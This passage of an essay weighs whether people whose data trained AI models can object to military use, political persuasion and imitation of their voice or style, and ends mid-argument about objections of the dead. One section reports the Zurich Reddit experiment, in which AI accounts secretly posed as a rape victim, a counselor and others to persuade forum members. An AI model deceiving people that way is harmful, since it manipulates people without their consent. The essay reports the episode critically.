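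The comparison is weaker in other ways. A drafted soldier must act under threat of prison and may have to kill someone himself, while a data contributor does not have to do anything further. The novelist can stay at her desk while the army uses the model, and De Hingh had already stopped playing when he heard about Vantor. The state has to make an exception for conscience because its demand on a soldier is so severe, and nothing a developer does to a contributor comes close.

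A contributor is more like a taxpayer, whose money mixes with everyone else's before officials decide what to buy. Tax objectors have had much less success than objectors to fighting. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), an Amish employer had refused to pay Social Security taxes. The Supreme Court reasoned that the tax system could not function if people could withhold money because they objected to how the government spent it, and used war as an example.

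But a developer can't rely on that reason. A state has to collect taxes from people who disagree with it, while no law requires anyone to supply Niantic Spatial with videos, and the company can easily do without any one player's. Contributing data burdens the conscience much less than being a soldier does, but a developer can relieve that burden much more easily than a state can relieve a taxpayer's.

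Since the 1970s, campaigners in the United States have proposed a fund that would receive pacifists' taxes and spend them only on nonmilitary purposes. Suppose a government collects $100 billion in taxes, including $1 billion from pacifists, and spends $15 billion on the army. It could spend the pacifists' $1 billion on schools, move $1 billion of other people's taxes from schools to the army, and leave both budgets unchanged. Critics can fairly call this bookkeeping, since other people's taxes would replace whatever the pacifists withheld from the army.

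A developer could do something similar by training a separate model for military customers without the objectors' data. The army would get a model about as good as before, just as it would still get its $15 billion. But the exclusion would be more real than the fund's, because the military model would never have learned from the objectors' work. That would satisfy the novelist if she mainly wants to keep her books out of war. Niantic Spatial might be able to afford a second model by using scans from its business customers. For a developer of large language models, the cost could be enormous, and leaving objectors out of every future model might be simpler.

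Neither the exemption from fighting nor the proposed fund gives pacifists any control over the war. A woman excused from service who demanded that the army also stop fighting might be right, but she would be making the same political argument as any other opponent of the war, and her exemption would not strengthen it. The comparison with conscientious objection therefore supports objectors' claims to be told about military customers and to have their data left out of future training where practical, but not a claim that the developer must turn the army away.

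### Supporters, voters and the people under attack

Some contributors would be pleased if their data helped an army. Van den Hoven himself said it would be good if the positioning system helped Ukraine win a just war, though he worried about it falling into the wrong hands. A Ukrainian player might have filmed the statues in her city for the game and now want her country's drones to navigate despite Russian jamming. She would have supplied the same kind of data as De Hingh, under the same terms, and would have at least as much at stake. Biobank donors were also divided, with 56.5% still willing to give tissue when told the research might help a government develop biological weapons.

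Niantic Spatial can leave out De Hingh's scans and the Ukrainian player loses almost nothing, because hers can stay in. But if it refuses all military customers because he objects, it overrides her wish to satisfy his. Contributors who disagree can each control their own data far more easily than they can each control the model. To settle how the model is used, they would need some way of deciding together, and the developer would still have to consider everyone outside the group.

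One of those outsiders is the public. In a democracy, voters and their representatives are supposed to decide whether the country fights and what weapons it has. The people whose data trained a model are a poor substitute for an electorate. Pokémon Go had more than 800 million downloads worldwide by 2018, and it would be strange if the US Army's equipment depended on the opinions of players in dozens of countries. And if models honored such objections, a pacifist who lost an election over defense spending could still get what voters had refused her because a model was trained on her novels.

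This is a strong argument against giving contributors a veto over an army, but it does not show that anyone must help the army. Except in emergencies, a democratic government that wants more tanks has to find a company willing to build them, and workers may refuse jobs at the factory. Developers, too, are free to refuse a contract for their own reasons. De Hingh cannot vote in US elections, so nobody can tell him he took part in the decision and lost. He may fairly ask not to be made to help with another country's war, although that request again covers only his own scans.

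The people whom the drones might attack have a much better claim to influence how the system is used than the players whose data trained it. They could lose their homes or their lives, whether or not they ever played the game. When a developer is deciding whether to sell to an army, a player's objection can draw attention to these people, but the objection should not count for more than their interests.

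### Weapons, supplies and medical work

Military work varies widely. A positioning system could guide an armed drone to a building, but it could also guide a truck carrying food or help a medic reach a wounded soldier. Niantic Spatial lists a partnership on flight simulation for US Coast Guard training, which many opponents of war would probably accept. The company also says its products help military personnel navigate and "minimize risk to human life." That is plausible for the personnel, but a drone that finds its target more reliably may increase the risk to people at the target.

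Pacifists have long disagreed about what counts as taking part in war. Some conscientious objectors have served as unarmed medics, while others refused because healed soldiers return to battle and a volunteer medic frees someone else to fight. Logistics is even harder to classify, since the same supply plan may deliver both food and ammunition. A developer cannot tell from the statement "I object to military use" whether a contributor would mind her work helping an army hospital. It would have to ask about specific uses, and the answers would split contributors into smaller groups.

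The difference between military uses matters less when deciding whether to leave out a contributor's data than when deciding what the model may do. If the novelist does not want her books to help even an army hospital, leaving them out would barely affect the patients, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether her objection is reasonable. But if a rule stopped the model from helping any soldier, wounded people could suffer because of her objection. The closer a use comes to killing, the stronger the case for restricting it, but that case depends on what the use does to people.

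A developer that promised its contributors "no weapons" could not always keep the promise by training the model to refuse military requests. A language model can sometimes detect from a request that a soldier is choosing a target, but a drone's positioning system only receives a picture and returns a location, and the picture may look the same whether the drone is carrying blood or explosives. The developer would have to keep its promise by choosing its customers carefully and limiting by contract what they may do with the system.

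## What follows from objections to political and ideological persuasion?

People write arguments to change minds, whereas a video of a statue has nothing to do with war until an engineer uses it to steer a drone. A model trained on those arguments can be used to persuade people of views the writers detest. Suppose a woman has spent ten years opposing the death penalty in online debates and has become good at it. She usually concedes a point early, then asks a question her opponent finds hard to answer. A developer trains a model on her comments, and a campaign uses the model to write speeches in favor of executions.

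### Helping, endorsing and being conscripted

The debater could complain that her comments help a bad cause, that people will think she supports it, or that the developer has used her speech against her will to promote a view she rejects.

The debater's objection to helping is the same as the pacifist's. If she mainly wants no part in the campaign, the developer can satisfy her by leaving her comments out of the training data. How much she helps depends on how persuasive the model is and how much of that persuasiveness comes from the writing of people like her. Researchers have measured some of this.

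A debater whose writing helped train a model might object that the model's speeches for a cause she opposes make her seem to endorse it. Whether they do depends on what the audience knows. If the campaign printed a sentence everyone knew was hers, some readers might conclude that she had changed sides. But a model's speech doesn't list the people whose writing was used in training, and voters can't form a false belief about a debater they have never heard of. This complaint matters far more when a model imitates a named person.

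Forcing people to carry a message they object to can be wrong even if nobody mistakes it for their own opinion. George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness in New Hampshire, covered the state motto, "Live Free or Die," on his license plate because it offended his beliefs, and spent 15 days in jail. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the state could not make him display the motto. Few people who saw the plate would have thought it expressed his opinion, since nearly every car in the state had the same motto.

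Maynard, however, had to display the motto himself whenever he drove. The debater doesn't have to say or display anything, and people can still read her old comments against the death penalty. The developer has exploited her skill without asking, which is closer to using her merely as a means than to forcing her to speak. As with the novelist, that complaint is mainly about the developer taking her comments.

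### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a delta (∆) to replies that make them reconsider.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes software that randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. The software then drafted 16 replies, had a language model choose the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner from an account that appeared to belong to a person. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

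| Condition | How the software wrote the replies | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Three commercial and open models saw only the post | 17% |
| Personalized | The same models also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from past posts | 18% |
| Community aligned | OpenAI's GPT-4o, after further training on forum comments that had won deltas | 9% |
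| Human baseline | Members wrote their own replies | 3% |

These rates probably overstate the models' advantage, because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that stayed on the forum. Across all posts, The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, although the two figures may not count replies in the same way. A delta is also a loose measure of political persuasion, since a poster who concedes a point about teachers' pay may still vote as before.

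In the community-aligned condition, the model was trained on forum members' writing and then used on members of the same forum. A member who won a delta in 2023 could have helped train a model that was used to try to change her mind in 2025. This condition was the least persuasive, but the extra training may not be the cause, because the other conditions drew on three models and this one used only GPT-4o. All of these models had probably already learned from many Reddit arguments.

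The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the members on April 26. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators would have refused permission. Their announcement in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed comments in which the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again.

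The moderators asked the university to apologize and to advise against publication. The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised to coordinate with communities before future experiments, but it considered the risks minimal and suppressing the results disproportionate. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study. 404 Media reported that Reddit, which had not known about the experiment, prepared legal demands against the researchers. The researchers then scrapped the study.

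The moderators objected to researchers testing persuasion on members, but said little about the use of members' comments as training data. They cited OpenAI's research as a better example, because the company had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects." The debater might not share their approval, and nobody asked the members whose winning comments trained GPT-4o. The complaint about deception, however, would have been just as strong whatever data the researchers had used to train their model.

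### How far models move political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a much larger set of experiments. In three surveys, 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The researchers compared their opinions with those of a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, by roughly 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

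Further training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. In one version, a second model scored several possible replies and picked the one most likely to persuade. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A writer whose work is somewhere in a web corpus therefore contributes almost nothing to a model's persuasiveness. Even if computing power fell in proportion to the text, leaving out the novelist's one part in 11.5 million would reduce the model's persuasiveness by far less than a millionth of a percentage point. But a collection of winning arguments might contain only a few thousand comments, and a skilled debater could have written dozens of them.

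People might worry more about an assistant that slips politics into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this with universal basic income, meaning regular government payments to everyone, partly because so many conversations offered a way to bring it up. After eight weeks, the estimated effect on a vote about the proposal was 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The experiment found no clear effect, but it could not rule out one large enough to decide a close election.

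The researchers also had 1,406 people each hold one open conversation with an AI assistant that argued against their existing view. Opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale, which the researchers estimated would change the vote by 21 percentage points. That is a very large effect for one conversation, but people in a survey have agreed to discuss the subject, and few voters would agree to discuss it with a campaign's chatbot.

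Tailoring a message seems to add little to its persuasive effect. PsyPost (2026) reports experiments in which neither personalized messages nor interactive chats changed attitudes more than one generic message did. In the Zurich results, personalized replies also did about as well as generic ones. Argyle et al. (2025) point out that models are useful for such comparisons because they can vary an argument while keeping its tone, style and format the same.

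So the debater's fear has some basis. A model can change many people's opinions when they knowingly discuss a subject with it, and developers can train it to be more persuasive. But the evidence doesn't show that her own comments make much difference.

### A rule that protects the audience

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. It allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. For example, a model should write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice if a user asks for one. It should refuse to write a letter that uses a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and offer a letter that isn't aimed at him personally.

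The rule applies even when the target asks for persuasion. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. The model should give him relevant information and the usual arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring its persuasion to him. Otherwise, as OpenAI explains, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

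OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, so a campaign that mass-produced the permitted speech could still lose its account. These policies became more important in April 2025, when the company stopped testing models for the risk of mass manipulation before release and said it would rely partly on its terms of use (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 revision kept the red line against manipulation.

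The ban on targeting would be justified even if no contributor had objected. The neighbor has a complaint against anyone who exploits his insecurities, even if everyone whose writing trained the model approved of the letter. One reason for the ban is that tailored messages are unusually persuasive, and evidence that personalization adds little weakens that reason. But a letter that preys on someone's fears treats him badly even if it fails to persuade him. Targeting also lets a campaign make incompatible promises to different groups, with less chance that anyone will compare them.

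The rule doesn't give the debater what she wants either, because OpenAI based it on what a message does to its audience, while her objection depends on which side the message supports. The model is allowed to write a speech to the whole country in favor of executions, which she would probably hate more than a letter to one neighbor, but not a tailored letter against executions, even if she would be glad to have her comments used that way.

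### Campaign songs and borrowed arguments

Musicians often object when politicians they dislike play their songs, and some of them succeed. ASCAP and BMI, which license songs in the United States on behalf of songwriters, offer political campaigns a license from which a songwriter can withdraw particular songs for purely political reasons, however much the campaign would pay. This is one of the clearest examples of an industry honoring a moral objection to a downstream use.

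The debater would like the same power over her arguments. But the songwriter can object because a campaign that plays her song uses the whole work, and because the crowd may recognize her and assume she approves. If the campaign instead hires a composer who grew up listening to her records to write a new anthem, she has no say over it unless it copies her. A speech written by a model is usually more like the new anthem than the original song.

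The songwriter's right also limits the campaign very little, which can play another song and keep promoting its cause. Unlike the songwriter, the debater would control which opinions other people could get help expressing if she could bar the model from arguing for the death penalty.

Suppose the speech does contain something recognizably hers, such as the question she always asks, now turned against her side. Her case is then more like the songwriter's, but what the campaign is doing is also more like quoting or parodying an opponent. In 1839 the abolitionist Theodore Weld, working with Angelina and Sarah Grimké, published *American Slavery As It Is*, which used slaveholders' newspaper advertisements for runaways as evidence of their cruelty. The slaveholders wrote those advertisements to recover people they claimed to own, and would have been furious to see them used to argue for abolition.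 They had no claim against Weld, and political debate would be much worse if they had.

Parodists need the same freedom, because people could silence their critics if criticism required permission. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a rap group's commercial parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, and observed that authors are unlikely to license works that ridicule them.

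Weld's readers knew who had written the advertisements and could judge what he did with them, but someone who hears the campaign's speech doesn't know that the model took the question from the debater. If the model copied a whole passage of hers without credit, she could reasonably call that plagiarism. But plagiarism would be wrong in a speech for or against the death penalty, so it doesn't support a rule against arguing for one side.

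### A model that could argue for almost nothing

A developer that let each contributor bar the model from views she rejects would soon have very little left. Suppose ten million people wrote the training text, and only one person in a million would object to a model arguing for some view. If their opinions are independent, the chance that none of the ten million objects is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

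or about 1 in 22,000. On most political questions, objectors are far more common than one in a million. They are also on both sides. The debater would stop the model from defending the death penalty, a murder victim's brother might stop it from defending abolition, and a student preparing for a debate could get help with neither.

If AI models refused to help either side, that would favor existing law and people who can afford speechwriters. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec warns against avoiding topics in a way that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's aim as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape." The debater can fairly ask to help shape it, but if every contributor had a veto, there would be little left for anyone to use.

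The model could argue for more views if it were barred only from those that most contributors reject, but this rule would hurt people with unpopular views, who most need to persuade others. Abolitionists were once a small minority, and the debater may also be in the minority if most people in her country support executions.

She has a better case when a developer collects arguments in order to teach a model to persuade. The developer then knows the purpose, and the collection is small enough that it can identify many of the writers and ask them before training begins. If she refuses, the developer can leave her comments out without limiting what anyone else may argue. The Zurich researchers would probably have lost little by leaving out such comments, since their models won more deltas without the extra training on the forum's best comments.

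## Do objections to imitation of a voice or style carry more weight?

The campaign for executions could harm the debater more by imitating her voice than by borrowing her arguments. With a short recording of her at a public meeting, it could have a model read its speech in her voice. Friends who heard it on the radio would think she had changed sides, and she might spend the rest of the campaign explaining that she had not.

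A copy of her voice identifies only her. When the model just borrowed her favorite question, nobody could tell from the speech that she had anything to do with it. She is also the subject of the recording, not just one of its millions of sources, so it is hard to accuse her of meddling in other people's affairs. A narrow rule would satisfy her. If contributors could block only imitations of their own voices, a model could still read any text aloud in another voice, and the campaign could still make its case.

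A ban on cloning the debater's voice also depends on her wishes, unlike a ban on helping to poison a reservoir. If she let a campaign against the death penalty use a synthetic version of her voice, and the campaign told listeners the voice was synthetic, nobody would have a complaint. The other campaign's speech is wrong largely because she would refuse to allow it.

The debater's reasons for refusing hardly matter. An actor may turn down a campaign because he abhors it or because the fee is too low, and the campaign must not clone his voice either way. The debater already has authority over her own voice and can use it to serve her convictions, whereas the pacifist novelist had to show that her moral conviction gave her authority over the army's model.

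### From a voice to a technique

People also complain about imitation of things that point to them less clearly, or not at all.

| What the model imitates | Example | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | A synthetic narrator that listeners take for a particular actor | Strong |
| Likeness | A realistic video of a teacher at a rally she never attended | Strong |
| One artist's style | A new picture in the manner of a living illustrator | Weak, unless viewers would think she made it |
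| A studio's style | A family photograph redrawn as a scene from a Studio Ghibli film | Weaker, since the style belongs to no one person |
| General technique | A watercolor wash, or a novel told in letters | None |

We recognize each other by voice and face, usually without question, and nobody can get a new voice after someone misuses an AI copy of theirs. A realistic fake also misleads people about what its subject has done. If a fake video shows a teacher joining a march, viewers will believe that the teacher marched. These reasons apply as much to people who have never published anything as to film stars.

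An illustrator's style consists of choices that other people can learn to make, and she probably learned some of them from others. A picture in her style shows how she might have drawn a harbor, but it doesn't imply that she drew it. For some artists, though, a style works almost like a signature. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that users of one image generator had included the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, in about 93,000 prompts. He feared that he would soon be unable to find his own work online among the imitations. Much of his complaint is about competition, but an artist also has a problem with identity if the public can't tell which pictures are his.

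Suppose an army commissions a recruiting poster in the style of a famous pacifist illustrator. If passersby would assume she drew it, her claim is nearly as strong as the debater's. A caption naming the real maker would make her claim much weaker. She might still hate the poster, but she would then be objecting to someone else's message in a style she helped develop.

### Living artists and Studio Ghibli

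OpenAI once set different rules for imitating an artist's style and for depicting a public figure. On March 25, 2025, it gave ChatGPT an image generator that could redraw a user's photograph in another style. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a report on the generator's risks, OpenAI acknowledged that an artist's name in a prompt could produce images resembling that artist's work, which had worried people in the creative community. It therefore "opted to take a conservative approach" and made the generator refuse requests for the style of a living artist. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

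According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it blocked artists' names but allowed studio styles so that fans could make creative work. Within days, users had turned vast numbers of family photographs and internet jokes into scenes resembling the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did the same to his profile picture. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, took the refusal to imitate individual artists to mean that the trend was over, but the refusal didn't cover studios. ChatGPT did turn down some Ghibli requests on copyright grounds, which The Decoder thought contradicted OpenAI's own policy.

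Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed *Spirited Away*, was alive and in his eighties. A user who couldn't get a picture by naming him could get much the same picture by naming the studio instead.

OpenAI's distinction between individual living artists and studios has some merit. Hundreds of animators made the Ghibli films, so no one person can give or refuse permission for them all, and fans have long drawn their favorite characters. The rule was also easy to apply, since software can look for a name. But if OpenAI meant to stop people from attributing pictures to someone who had not made them, the rule should have depended on what viewers would believe rather than on the name the user typed. If it meant to give living artists control over their style, the rule should also have protected Ghibli's living animators. Even an illustrator working alone could have lost protection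 by registering a company and working under its name.

Miyazaki may have had moral grounds to object to some of the pictures. The White House posted a Ghibli-style image of a weeping, handcuffed woman whom immigration officers had arrested, and the Israeli army posted Ghibli-style images of its soldiers. Jackson quotes Miyazaki's remark in 2016 that AI-generated art was "creepy stuff" and that he would never want to use it. He was reacting to a demonstration of a computer-animated figure that dragged itself along by its head, so the remark is a poor guide to what he would think of a stranger's family portrait. His opposition to war is better documented. He skipped the 2003 Academy Awards, where *Spirited Away* won, because he did not want to visit a country that was bombing Iraq.

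If Miyazaki objected to pictures of soldiers in his style, anyone who admired him would have a reason to stop making them. It is harder to show that he would have a claim against the people who made them. The trend of imitating his style was so well known that few viewers can have thought he drew the pictures, and an army would have been free to hire human artists to work in the same style.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI still refuses to imitate living artists. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published on April 21, mentions neither artists' styles nor the opt-out for public figures. It warns that greater realism could make fake images of real people more convincing, and says that such deepfakes break OpenAI's usage policies. It also describes the safeguards as resting on the same foundations as those of the previous version, so the refusal may have survived. The Model Spec's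 sentence about respecting creators doesn't settle the matter, because neither it nor its examples mention style.

Artists cannot rely much on a refusal of this kind. OpenAI introduced it while learning how people used the generator, and did not describe it as something it owed artists. That seems roughly right for style. A company may reasonably decline to imitate a living illustrator out of consideration for her, but it does not necessarily wrong her if it later changes its mind, even if she is disappointed.

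### Two voice actors and their clones

A dispute over voices has gone further in court. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) recounts that the actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were hired through the freelancing site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020 by people who later turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. The actors allege that Lovo's employees told Lehrman his recordings were for academic research only, and told Sage hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman later heard what sounded like his voice on a podcast. According to the complaint, Lovo was selling clones of both actors' voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

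On July 10, 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims against Lovo. He let them continue to sue for breach of contract and for violation of their right of publicity, which is a person's right to control the commercial use of his or her identity. Copyright did little for them because it covers a recording, not the voice in it. The federal statute expressly lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one.

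Reports differ on whether the judge let the voice actors' copyright claims against Lovo over AI training proceed. The BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* lists them among the claims that would proceed, but Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judge only allowed the actors to amend them. He also did not decide whether Lovo had done what the actors allege.

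The actors' contract claim concerns what Lovo told them when it asked for the recordings, while their publicity claim concerns the finished clones. If Lovo had cloned their voices from their published advertisements without speaking to them, they would have had no contract to enforce but could still have complained that Lovo was selling their voices.

### What the law protects

American law on the voices and faces of living people comes mostly from the states, and it varies a great deal:

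- New York forbids anyone to use a person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent.
- California makes a person who knowingly uses someone else's voice or likeness to sell things pay at least $750. Its statute exempts news, public affairs and political campaigns.
- Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual," whether it is the actual voice or a simulation. It applies to people who knowingly publish an unauthorized voice and to companies that supply tools made mainly for producing one.

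The debater would have trouble suing under New York's statute, because a campaign speech is not obviously advertising or trade, or under California's, which explicitly exempts campaigns. Tennessee's is the most promising, but its rule on tools would probably not reach the developer of a general-purpose model, since imitating people without permission is not such a model's main function. She might also sue for defamation if the speech damaged her reputation.

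Federal law covers a few specific abuses. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid notice. A broader bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give every individual a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorized ones (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. It still needed votes in the full Senate and the House.

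The version of the bill that senators introduced in April 2025 would have let a living person license this right for at most ten years at a time, and only with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. These limits would rule out blanket consent and help the audiobook narrator in Pistilli and Trevelin's example.

Trendacosta (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas. A platform that risks liability for hosting a replica has good reason to remove lawful parodies too, because it loses almost nothing by removing too much.

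Denmark has taken a similar approach through its Copyright Act. Nine parties agreed in June 2025 to protect people against the sharing of digital imitations, according to Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry. The European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes two provisions in the draft that followed, one covering realistic imitations of anybody's appearance or voice and another covering imitations of artists' performances. According to AEPO-ARTIS's unofficial translation, *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), the first provision would protect "all natural persons, including foreign nationals," whether or not they perform for a living.

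Early drafts of the Danish law gave starting dates of March 31 and then July 1, 2026, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill until October 8. She hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Until then, Danes have to rely on marketing law, criminal law, data protection law and unwritten principles that courts have developed.

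Preiss (2026) reported in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* that the European Commission had asked Denmark to revise an earlier draft and questioned whether intellectual property law was the right way to protect personal characteristics. The doubt is reasonable because copyright lets an author sell a song outright, and a singer who sold her voice on those terms could no longer object to anything the buyer made it say. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also noted that the rules would bind large platforms only within Denmark, so people elsewhere could still see imitations that were blocked there.

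Both bills depend on whom an imitation resembles. Neither asks what data trained the model that made it.

### Parodists and students

An imitation cannot wrong someone merely by identifying them, because every parody of a person does that. An impressionist mocking a president needs the audience to recognize the president. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that Denmark's deepfake bill would still allow satire, parody, and political and social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others.

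Someone turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told B.T. that she finds it deeply intrusive to see her own face and body manipulated this way, even if such a video ends with the word "satire". So a label does not remove the whole complaint, although it would for most imitations of style. But she also respects Denmark's strong tradition of satire, and would let the courts decide when satire is only an excuse.

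The debater has entered public argument and should expect some mockery. If the campaign broadcast a squeaky caricature of her conceding point after point, listeners would learn the campaign's opinion of her without being misled about her own views. A realistic speech in her voice can't be defended this way, because most listeners would think she had given it. The case for tolerating even obvious fakes is weaker when they depict a private person, such as a teacher whose pupils put her face in a humiliating video, because the public gains so little from them.

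Art students imitate too, and one may spend a year copying a living painter's brushwork until even her dealer would be unsure who painted a picture. The painter has no claim against him unless he signs her name or lets a buyer believe that she painted it. If she refuses commissions from casinos on principle, he may still accept one, since it would be odd if her principles bound everyone who had studied her work.

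A developer can fairly ask why a model should face a stricter rule than a student who imitates a painter's style. A model can make far more pictures than the student, and much faster, which gives the painter a far more serious complaint about competition and perhaps a stronger case for payment. But the volume doesn't make any one picture look more like a statement from her. The US Copyright Office reached a similar position in its July 2024 report on digital replicas. It recommended a federal law to protect everyone's voice and likeness but advised against including artistic style, though it took artists' worries about imitation seriously.

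### A voice that was never in the data

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that spoke in a voice called Sky. The voice reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

Johansson then disclosed that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system, and that she had declined. Two days before the demonstration, he had contacted her agent and asked her to reconsider. She said the voice was so similar to hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference. OpenAI withdrew Sky, but Altman said the company had never intended the voice to resemble Johansson's and had cast another actress before approaching her. The Washington Post reported that documents and recordings supported his account of the casting.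 The other actress said through her agent that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

If this is true, Johansson contributed no data to Sky. The voice came from someone else, who agreed to the work and spoke naturally. Johansson's complaint about Sky still seems more serious than the novelist's about the army's supply plan, even though hers would be the weaker claim on any theory that bases claims on supplying data.

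American courts had already dealt with human imitators. In the 1980s an advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial for Ford. She refused, so it hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a company may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell its product, because doing so appropriates the singer's identity.

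Tom Waits turned down offers to appear in commercials because he believed that musicians damage their integrity by making them, and he had said so for years. When Frito-Lay's advertising agency hired a singer to imitate him in a corn chip commercial, Waits sued. The jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation, including $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings, and another $2 million in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld these awards in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), so a company had to pay for ignoring his moral objection even though the commercial used none of his recordings.

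These cases don't settle the dispute over Sky, because Ford's and Frito-Lay's agencies clearly set out to imitate. OpenAI denied doing so, and the evidence is mixed. The order of events supports the company, but Altman's repeated requests and his one-word post suggest he at least welcomed the resemblance. NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky's voice with those of about 600 actresses. Johansson's was closer to Sky's than 98% of the others were, but Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's often scored higher.

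The actress who voiced Sky also has a claim to be heard, in her case literally. If Johansson could forbid every voice that resembled her own, a less famous woman would lose work because of how she naturally sounds. The problem grows quickly if everyone has the same right. Suppose one voice in 10,000 could pass for any given person's. Among ten million people, each would then have about

10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000

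doubles, and a rule against resemblance would leave hardly any voice for a model to use. The rule has to concern whether a company uses a voice to make people think of a particular person, or allows them to believe that the person took part. Under that rule, OpenAI could have kept the actress's voice if it had told listeners clearly whose it was and left *Her* out of the publicity.

A person's strongest claim over a model's output seems to rest on whether people can recognize them in it. Supplying training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for that claim. A narrator whose thousand hours of recordings helped train a model has no such claim if the model speaks only in an unrecognizable blend of voices. Tom Waits would have one against a model that advertised corn chips in his voice, even if it had been trained only on recordings of his imitators.

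The pacifist novelist can use the same claim to stop a model from writing a recruiting letter under her name, even if the developer never copied anything from her books. The claim does not help her against the supply plan, because nobody would connect it with her.

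## Do the objections of the dead count?

Many of the people whose books, letters and recordings trained AI models are dead, and others will die while developers are still using their work. If the pacifist novelist dies next year, her novels will stay in the training data and the army will keep its model. But a claim must belong to somebody, and she will no longer exist. *The interests of the dead* quotes the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who thought that duties to the dead commit us to an absurdity: "We owe X to P, and there is no P."

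### How a later event could wrong someone who has died

Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, though he never finds out. Most people think this is a misfortune for him. Similarly, a use of data can apparently wrong a living donor who never hears of it. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2026) explains why many philosophers take such cases to support the possibility of harm after death. If an event can be bad for someone without affecting her experience, the fact that the dead experience nothing doesn't show that nothing can be bad for them.

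But the betrayed man exists while his friends are laughing at him, and the dead novelist does not exist while the army is using its model. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, at first replied that some interests outlive the person, as the debts of an estate do. He later gave this up because it made each interest sound like a little person. In 1984 he and George Pitcher both defended a different answer, that the victim is the person who was once alive. Pitcher called an event a misfortune for someone, in a passage that Hauskeller (2017) quotes, if it goes against "one or more of his more important desires and interests." Applied to the novelist, the argument runs roughly as follows:

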